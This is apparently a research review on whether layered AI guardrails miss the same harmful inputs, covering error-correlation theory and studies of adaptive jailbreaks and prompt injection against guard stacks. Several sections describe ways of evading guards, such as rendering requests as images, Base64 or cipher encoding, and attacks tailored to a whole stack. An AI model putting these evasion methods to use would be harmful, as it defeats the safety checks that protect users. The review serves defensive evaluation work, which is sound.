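The study that most closely matches guardrails, *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), counted only misses. It made true statements false by changing a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. Three small models from different companies then decided whether to accept each statement, with no reference text to check it against. The average φ between their misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names.

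Zhou and Lin measured how often all three models accepted the same false statement, excluding statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, also failed to recognise as false. The three models all accepted 15.9% of the 214 remaining statements with a changed number, about 3 times the rate predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. They all accepted 3.1% of the 286 with a changed name, about 18 times the predicted rate. The correlations are nearly equal, but the ratios differ widely because of the effect of low miss rates described earlier.

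When the same three models received a trusted reference text along with each statement, they never all accepted the same false statement in either group. The same happened with 190 false scientific claims, where unanimous misses fell from 10 to none, although individual models' remaining misses were still correlated. The overlap therefore depended on what the models were given to read, not only on the models themselves.

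In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges that chose the better of two answers, and found that the errors of more capable models overlapped more. Five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each used with two different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, the average was 0.56. These three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

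The pattern held on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the average correlation among the three was 0.60.

Mixing vendors again made little difference. On the general test, Hossain and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs in that panel were all between models from different companies.

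The average correlation was lower when a leading model was paired with a small one, at 0.07 on the general test and 0.17 on the safety data. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and a judge that weak would probably add many false alarms under the any-block rule.

All these judges are chat models, and Yang lists other kinds of judges as still to be tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though its judges grade work against a list of criteria, not for safety. It tests two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These might err on different cases from judges that reason before they answer.

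Rao and Callison-Burch found that three LLM judges usually repeated the errors that two decision models made with the most confidence. For one model, 96% of the judges' verdicts on those items repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other model, the figure was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

These percentages may not apply directly to guardrails, for two reasons. First, the second decision model is an adapted language model, so it differs less from the LLM judges than its output format suggests. Second, an "error" in this study is a disagreement with the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that if the raters followed unwritten conventions, every model would differ from them in the same direction. A dangerous command that gets past two guardrails is a more clear-cut failure than a grade that two models set lower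 than a person would.

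## Why do different guardrails miss the same inputs?

Two guardrails may miss the same item because they share, for example, a training set or a base model. They may also both miss it because it is hard to recognise, even if they have nothing in common. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this second cause about forty years ago.

### Some items are harder than others

Engineers once hoped to make software for systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run every version and use the majority's answer. This scheme, called N-version programming, relied on the multiplication argument because it assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

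Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that need not follow. They gave each input a number, θ, which is the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. For guardrails, θ is an item's difficulty, or the chance that a guardrail picked at random would miss it. Suppose a developer picks two guardrails at random, with no connection between the choices. On any single item they miss independently, so the chance that both miss is θ². Averaging over all harmful items gives:

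joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is the layers' average miss rate, so the first term is what multiplication predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from item to item, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard. If some items are harder than others, the variance is positive, so guardrails picked this way do worse on average than multiplication predicts.

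Suppose that for 90% of harmful items, each guardrail has a 2% chance of missing the item, and for the other 10%, it has an 82% chance. Each guardrail's overall miss rate is then 10%.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate with this mix of items | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 0.01% |

Of 1,000 harmful items, the first layer misses 18 of the 900 easy ones and 82 of the 100 hard ones. The second layer catches nearly all of the 18 but only about 15 of the 82. After that, almost all the remaining items are hard, and each further layer catches about 18% of them. Getting the joint miss rate below 1% would take twelve layers.

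In this example, the miss correlation φ between any two layers is 0.64, higher than for any pair of judges in Yang's main test, yet the layers share no data, code or author. A high φ therefore does not by itself show that two guardrails have a common flaw.

A low miss rate doesn't show that guardrails miss inputs independently. Eckhardt and Lee point out that if most inputs cause no failures and a few cause some, the failures are correlated, however rare they are. In one of their examples, versions of a program fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Running five versions and taking a majority vote cuts failures by a factor of about 100, but if the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take seventeen versions, when five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent how difficulty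 varied across inputs in this example because there was little data to estimate it from.

The model's result is also an average over many possible pairs of guardrails, so two particular guardrails might miss entirely different items without refuting the model.

### Layers built to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when developers deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each item, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

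joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative when items that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

In the example above, suppose the developer replaces the second layer with one built differently. The new layer also misses 82% of one tenth of the items and 2% of the rest, but its hard tenth doesn't overlap with the first layer's. Each layer still has a miss rate of 10%, but the joint miss rate falls from 6.8% to 0.36%, about a third of the 1% we get by multiplying the two miss rates. If the two hard tenths overlapped only by chance, the joint miss rate would be exactly 1%.

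Littlewood and Miller show that versions built with different design decisions are likely to behave differently. For some systems that need only one working version, they derive the best way to divide the available methods among the versions. A guardrail stack under the any-block rule is this type of system, because one guardrail is enough to catch an input. They found no equally simple answer for systems that need two working versions out of three.

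This result shows only what is possible, and a developer still has to find two methods for which different items are hard. Yang's pairs of a rule layer and a judge had nearly independent misses on the original test actions, but no pair had measurably fewer shared misses than independence would predict.

Stacked guardrails may also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. The same could happen to guardrails if their developers all patch them against the same published attacks, though this is an inference from the software case.

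### Separately written programs and antivirus engines

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption behind N-version programming. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program.

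Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California failed on all of them.

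Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these two cases. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

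Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the difficulty model. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes and leave behind the ones many people make.

The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson conclude only that redundant programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. For guardrails, the closest parallel is probably two rule layers written by different people, who may well forget the same dangerous commands.

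Antivirus engines resemble guardrails more closely, since each engine either flags a file or lets it through. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, by Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, examines how much detection improves when a defender combines engines. It uses the verdicts of 32 antivirus products on 1,599 pieces of malware, which a network of honeypots (decoy machines) collected over 178 days. *Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, returns to this work and describes the gains from combining engines as significant.

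A second layer can catch a good deal even when its misses are correlated with the first layer's, however, so a gain in detection is not evidence of independence. The antivirus results suggest that a second filter of the same general kind will catch something, but they don't support multiplying the engines' miss rates. Another paper on antivirus engines, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, notes that security engineers commonly recommend using several different detection systems, but that evidence of how well this variety works is rare.

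### Shared training data and labels

Many guardrails are guard models, which are language models further trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them and listed the training data for each. Six of the 18, four from Meta and two from Google, were trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

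Guards that share training data plausibly have some of the same gaps. Wu and colleagues' list is evidence that guards share training data, but not that they miss the same items, because the paper reports only how each guard performed alone.

The best direct test of whether shared training examples cause joint misses uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. They counted a joint miss when two models both accepted a false claim. They trained two kinds of probe, normally using the same examples for both probes in a pair. When they trained the two probes on separate halves of the data instead, the correlation between their errors fell by about 0.04 for one kind of probe and didn't fall for the other. The rate of joint misses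 didn't change for either kind.

So training on the same examples explained little of the overlap between these probes. But the two halves came from the same datasets, and people had labelled them in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't test how much overlap comes from guards sharing a labelling policy, the rules for what counts as harmful.

If two guards follow policies that leave out the same subject, both will let it through, even if they work differently inside. Google's ShieldGemma guards check for four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The TRACE test covers nine categories, including data privacy and reckless financial or medical advice. The TRACE results don't establish how often shared policy gaps cause joint misses in deployed stacks.

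Labelling errors can also hide joint misses. In TRACE, three language models voted on whether each text was safe, and people relabelled an item only when none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. If the three models tend to miss the same harmful texts as the guards, the test records those texts as safe and counts the guards as correct for passing them. Two layers could then look better, and more independent, than they are.

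### Base models, vendors and families

Guard models also share base models, the general-purpose language models that their developers build on. Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, 14 are built on a version of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Meta's larger LlamaGuard-3 are both built on Llama 3.1, so a developer who installs both gets guards from two vendors with the same base model.

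Most evidence that common origins lead to common errors comes from exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

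On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with about 7. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with only 2 points more, and models of average accuracy from different companies still agreed about 60% of the time. Some pairs agreed for no obvious reason. For example, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

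These percentages don't translate directly into joint miss rates. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same one when both were wrong. A guardrail can be wrong about a harmful item only by letting it through, so the joint miss rate of two guardrails is how often both are wrong about the same harmful item.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes in this study, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure that adjusts for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. The trend also matches what Hossain and colleagues found among judges that compare answers.

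Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This evidence is directly about grading, but it also gives developers some reason to worry when an LLM judge checks an agent that runs on a similar model, because the judge may accept the mistakes the agent is likely to make.

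Pairing models from different families, such as one Llama and one Qwen, helped only slightly when Gorbett and colleagues tested it on 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the joint miss rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint miss rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

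A lower correlation reduced joint misses only slightly because about half of them in these tests came from p₁p₂, the part of the formula that correlation doesn't affect. Individual pairs varied far more than the two groups did, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether the two models have different names. Yang's comparison of judges from different vendors suggests the same.

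Using probes to read models' activations, instead of relying on their written answers, did not make errors more independent. At matched rates of accepting claims, pairs of probes shared 9.1% of the possible misses and pairs of written answers shared 13.3%. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' better accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes only with probes and answers only with answers, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining a probe with an LLM judge.

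Structural similarity between two models' responses may be a better guide to whether they share errors than the vendor's name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together, after removing the effects of length and of how often each character appears. Texts with a common structure compress better together than separately. Pairs that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmark families tested, though the association was modest. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once this structural distance was held fixed.

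Tieman and Markou found that groups of five models chosen for structural distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs no labelled data, so it could be an inexpensive way to shortlist layers. But they tested it on exam questions with a vote, and the reduction in errors was much smaller than independence would bring.

### Difficulty or a common flaw?

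To say that models fail together "too often", we need a baseline for how often to expect it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

The number is less striking than it looks because every pair of errors contains the same outcome. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast probability. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. The correlation between their errors would still be 0.8.

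Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more broadly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict, even if nothing else connects them. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, and the 2026 paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses a standard method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. After adjusting for difficulty, Jo and colleagues found that most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

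Difficulty may explain less than this result suggests, because the result depends on which models are analysed together. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation among them reappeared as models from other companies were added. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' mistakes. If all the models are alike, the mistakes peculiar to them make questions look hard, so the method attributes their similarity to difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint errors.

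The choice of baseline doesn't change how much a stack lets through. If two layers miss the same 68 of 1,000 harmful items, those 68 get past both. The baseline does matter for deciding what to do about them. Changing vendors won't help much if the items are hard for every guardrail on the market, but adding another type of guardrail will help if they are hard for only one type.

Difficulty therefore has to be defined across all the layers a developer could install. An estimate based only on language models would have rated the actions that got past three of Yang's judges as hard, even though the rule layer caught most of them.

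### Content that a layer cannot read

The clearest and simplest common cause is that neither layer receives the harmful content in a form it can read. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to three guards, first as text and then as pictures of the same text. Two accept only text, and the third also accepts images.

| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as an image |
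|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The images showed the requests in plain words. The text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, half of them chosen to look suspicious. Guards that were bad at judging images would probably have blocked some harmless requests as well as missing harmful ones. The two text-only guards gave the same verdict every time because they never received the images.

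In the difficulty model, a request in an image has a difficulty of 100% for any text-only guard. Suppose one harmful request in ten arrives as an image, and two text-only guards each miss 5% of the rest, independently. Each guard then misses 14.5% of all harmful requests. Multiplying these rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 2.1%, but the actual rate is 10.2% because both guards miss every image. Adding more text-only guards cannot bring it below 10%. A tester who ran both guards on text alone would find a φ of zero and correctly conclude that they were independent on text, but would not detect the misses they share on images.

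Whether such a gap leads to harm depends on the model behind the guards. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested refused most of the requests by itself. Another, Pixtral, gave a harmful answer to 60% of the image requests with no guard. The rate was 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images. This is direct evidence that guards miss the same inputs because they don't read the same channel, and that a guard that does read it can catch those inputs.

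A layer may also receive content that it can't interpret. Some prompts in TRACE hide a request with a simple cipher or with Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The original LlamaGuard, WildGuard and Alibaba's Octopus all had an F1 score of zero on these prompts, which means they caught none of the harmful ones, although WildGuard and Octopus scored 86% and 83% on the full set of prompts.

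Against encoded requests, the three guards together gave no more protection than any one of them alone. By the usual signs of diversity they would make a well-chosen stack, since they come from different developers, have different base models and list no training set in common. Octopus had even been trained on data from S-Eval, the collection that supplied TRACE's harmful prompts.

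## What happens when an attacker adapts to the guardrails?

The tests described so far mostly used fixed collections of harmful items, but a real attacker can search for whatever the guardrails miss. Yang therefore warns that a stack's near-perfect independence score offers no assurance against an attacker who targets the items that all its guardrails miss.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, set out the theory for pairs of intrusion detectors. They start from the formula for software built in different ways, where the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Each term is an average over attacks, weighted by how often each one arrives, and the attackers control those weights.

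In a hypothetical stack of two guardrails, each layer misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 80% of a rarer kind. Within each kind, the two layers' misses are independent.

| Share of attacks of the rarer kind | Each layer's miss rate | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.18 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.58 | 32% |
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 64% |

The layers are the same in every row. A developer who tested them on the first mix would expect 1.5% of attacks to get through, but an attacker who discovers the rarer kind will send only that kind. As more attacks get through, the miss correlation φ rises and then falls back to zero, so a low φ can accompany a very high joint miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, because an average over one mix of attacks is of little use once the mix changes.

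### Seven layers and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven guardrails against attacks that adapt to it. They put the stack around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, they used an automated attack, supplied with the identity of the layer it faced, to try to get a harmful answer. They ran the attack on each layer three times, then repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

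Two of the layers are filters that look for statistically odd text, and two are probes that read the model's activations at different depths. The others are a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a "perturbation aggregator". The aggregator has the model answer several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority, whether that majority refused or complied.

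In this study, a layer missed an attack if the model still gave a harmful answer with that layer in place, as judged by an automated grader that sometimes made mistakes. With no guardrails, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests, so a layer that does nothing would have a miss rate of about 74%, not 100%. The guard model cut the rate to 3% and the aggregator to 65%. The other five layers made no detectable difference.

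Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about such a stack:

- Are the same requests vulnerable behind each layer? The attacker writes different prompts for each layer, and the tester compares which of the 100 requests eventually succeeded.
- Do two layers miss the same input? Both layers receive identical prompts. The formula for the joint miss rate of two layers applies only to this case.
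- What gets through the assembled stack? The attacker faces all the layers running together.

Testing attacks against each guardrail separately does not show whether an attacker can get past both. Suppose an attacker can get all 100 requests past a text filter by writing fluent prompts, and all 100 past a guard model by disguising the subject. If the guard model catches all the fluent prompts and the filter catches all the disguised ones, none of these prompts gets past both layers. To beat the pair, the attacker needs a prompt that is both fluent and well disguised, and neither test involved searching for one.

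The assembled stack is more complicated because some layers alter what later layers receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work confused the first two questions by describing layers as failing "on the same inputs" when the attacker had given each layer different ones.

### The control with no guardrails

When the attacker targeted each layer separately, the same requests tended to succeed against different layers. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Those values are as high as those Yang found between LLM judges and look like evidence of shared blind spots.

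To check, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no guardrails. The attack involves chance, so the runs did not succeed on exactly the same requests. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. Since no guardrail was present, this correlation can only come from the requests, the model, the attack and the grading.

No pair of guardrails was distinguishable from 0.62. Five pairs were above it, but by at most 0.026, while the three control values differed from each other by up to 0.094. The typical 95% interval for a pair was about 0.34 wide.

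Most of the correlation came from the difficulty of the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Adjusting for it reduced the average φ among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. When they instead fitted a statistical model to all the results, the share due to difficulty was 83%.

This measure of difficulty avoids part of the problem that Jo and colleagues identified, because it doesn't use the guardrails' own mistakes to decide which requests are hard. The share is still specific to the test. With pairs of LLM judges and no attacker adapting to them, Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and whether reviews counted as misses.

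The layers were not independent, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero. But the control shows that the experiment can't attribute the correlation to anything the guardrails have in common. Most of these pairs could hardly have produced a different result, because a run against a layer that barely affects the attack is almost another run against the unprotected model, and two such runs should correlate at about 0.62. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether two effective layers would share blind spots.

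### Layers that changed nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every layer the same 800 prompts. These were the final prompts from only one of the three runs of the attacks on each of the seven layers and on the unprotected model. One of the text filters and one of the probes had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts and both passed on Vicuna's own answers. That φ is therefore not evidence that the two layers shared every blind spot.

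The other text filter blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts in any test like this, because a layer whose results correlate almost perfectly with the unprotected model's contributes almost nothing.

Counting blocked prompts would not have shown how many successful attacks each guardrail prevented. On Llama 2, the more active of the two probes blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.52 because many of those prompts would have worked.

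### What got through the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each layer separately might predict the stack's joint miss rate by counting the requests that got past every layer in those tests. The table compares that prediction with the actual rate when the attacker attacked the assembled stack on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
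| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Probe + refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text filter + aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The six layers let through 57% of the requests, 10 percentage points more than predicted. Multiplying their separate miss rates would have given about 14%. The best single layer, the aggregator, let through 65%, and adding the other five lowered that by only about 7 points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

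With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to tell the prediction, the stack and the guard model apart. The seven-layer stack also refused most of the harmless requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but chance probably explains a good part of it too. If two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both will succeed on only about 67%. A prediction that counts only the requests that succeeded in every separate test will therefore be too low even if the layers do nothing. For example, neither text filter blocked any of the prompts aimed at it, so the two had little opportunity to interact, yet the prediction was still 7 points too low. With six separate tests, a vulnerable request has more chances to fail once by luck and drop out of the count.

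Under either explanation, the separate tests made the stack look safer than it was. The same happened on Llama 2, where the six layers together let through 6.3%, not the predicted 1.3%, and the refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%.

### A different attack or a different model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna tests with a second automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts per request. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against each layer on its own.

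| Layer | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Probe, early in the network | 75% | 21% |
| Probe, middle of the network | 73% | 21% |
| Text filter (odd tokens) | 74% | 24% |
| Text filter (unlikely text) | 72% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second attack had far fewer tries, so it should have done worse than the first, and it did against six of the seven layers. But it got past the guard model six times as often, so the guard model must be weaker against this kind of attack.

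The ranking of the layers changed too. Under the second attack, the refusal prompt was the best of the seven layers, while the guard model let through nearly as much as no guardrail would. A developer who had seen only the first attack would have kept the guard model and discarded the refusal prompt as useless.

The correlations also changed considerably under the second attack, though the layers and the model were the same. Two runs against the unprotected model correlated at only 0.30, and φ for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the average, down from 71%. Again, no pair stood out from the control.

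Changing the model had a similar effect. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded against the unprotected model on only about 15% of requests, and difficulty accounted for 34% of the correlation. The control was too unstable to use, at 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 for the three pairs of runs. The first two runs gave the 0.50, and no pair of guardrails exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result until the third run.

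One layer, the aggregator, may have stopped working on Llama 2. On identical prompts, it cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but it made no clear difference on Llama 2. On one set of Llama 2 prompts, the rate was higher with the aggregator (53%) than without it (42%), though that could be chance.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) shows that, without guardrails, jailbreak success depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. Across 19 attacks on six models, all tested on the same benchmark of 100 harmful requests, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One attack succeeded on 2% of requests with Llama 2 and 100% with Llama 3. Another, allowed the same number of tries, succeeded on 97% with Llama 2 and 30% with Llama 3. A request's difficulty therefore depends on the attack and the model, so a developer can't assume that difficulty measured in one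 test will hold in another.

A guard model's accuracy can also fall sharply when no attacker is targeting it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts not taken from public datasets. A φ calculated from public prompts could be just as unrepresentative, since it depends on the same verdicts.

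### Newer and stronger systems

Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only single user prompts, not long conversations or instructions planted in material an agent reads. There is no good reason to expect a current commercial stack to let through 57% of harmful requests or to show a φ near 0.6.

The gap between fixed and adapted attacks appears in newer systems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested guardrails against prompt injection on an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Standard attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs against three of their stacks. When they tailored attacks to each complete stack, the success rate rose to 8% for one two-layer stack, 11% for another and 8% for a four-layer stack.

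The four layers gave no more measured protection than the better pair, even though the agent could finish only 5% of its harmless tasks with them in place. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so a measured rate of 8% could reflect a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The guardrails still helped, since without them the attacks tailored to the three stacks succeeded in 18%, 44% and 14% of runs respectively.

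Chen and colleagues also ran a small automated search, with at most five tries per task, and found a successful attack on every stack. The attack that beat the four-layer stack failed when they replayed it against the agent with no guardrails. They explain that the search had fitted the attack to the text after the layers changed it. An attack on a stack can therefore depend on its layers, and testing the unprotected agent would not reveal this.

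Much stronger stacks exist. Anthropic's final system in the study by Cunningham and colleagues combines a probe with a separate classifier. It had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, which took testers an estimated 1,736 hours. That rate isn't comparable with Alotaibi and Ahmed's 57%, because they counted a request as missed if any prompt eventually worked, often after hundreds of tries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of breaches by the total number of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also counted a breach as serious only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

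### Layers that almost never fail

The fewer attacks a layer misses, the harder it is to measure whether its misses overlap with another layer's. If it misses very few in a test, φ carries almost no information, and if it misses none, φ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The guard model on Vicuna had this problem. It missed about 3 requests in 100, while most of the other layers missed about 74. With miss rates that far apart, φ between the guard model and one of those layers can't exceed about 0.10, even if that layer misses everything the guard model misses. If the layer catches just one of those three requests, φ drops to about −0.03.

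For the guard model and one of the probes, φ was −0.03 in one run and 0.09 and 0.10 in the other two. Even if two such layers were independent, all three of the guard model's misses would have about a 40% chance of falling among the other layer's 74, which would put φ at its maximum. The low φ values for the guard model's pairs are therefore not evidence that it misses different requests from the other layers.

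More testing helps, but the number of inputs needed grows quickly. If two layers each miss one harmful input in 1,000 and have a φ of 0.1, a tester would need about 100,000 harmful inputs to expect ten joint misses. Those inputs would have to be good attacks and reasonably different from one another. Anthropic's testers made more than 100,000 attempts and found one serious breach, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation.

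Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measurement against effective guardrails as an open problem. Comparing the layers' scores partly avoids this problem, because a layer scores every input, including those it catches. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers. The scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught more attacks than using either score alone.

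That is reasonable evidence for combining a probe with a classifier, but it doesn't give a joint miss rate. Two layers may rank most attacks differently and still both give low scores to the few that matter. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used to evaluate it. Those exchanges were a fixed set, so no attacker had adapted to the combination.

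## How do false alarms add up across layers and sessions?

Yang points out that a harmful item gets through the stack only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can raise a false alarm. Each added layer is therefore another chance to block something harmless. An agent that takes hundreds of actions in a session can also trigger a false alarm on each one.

### The formula and its bounds

A harmless item gets through the stack only if every layer lets it through. If the layers' false alarm rates are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₖ, and their false alarms are independent, then:

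stack's false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₖ)

Five layers at 2% each give 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

If the layers aren't assumed to be independent, the stack's false alarm rate has the same limits as with two layers. It is at least the highest rate of any single layer and at most the sum of the layers' rates. The table applies these limits to five layers that each have a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate.

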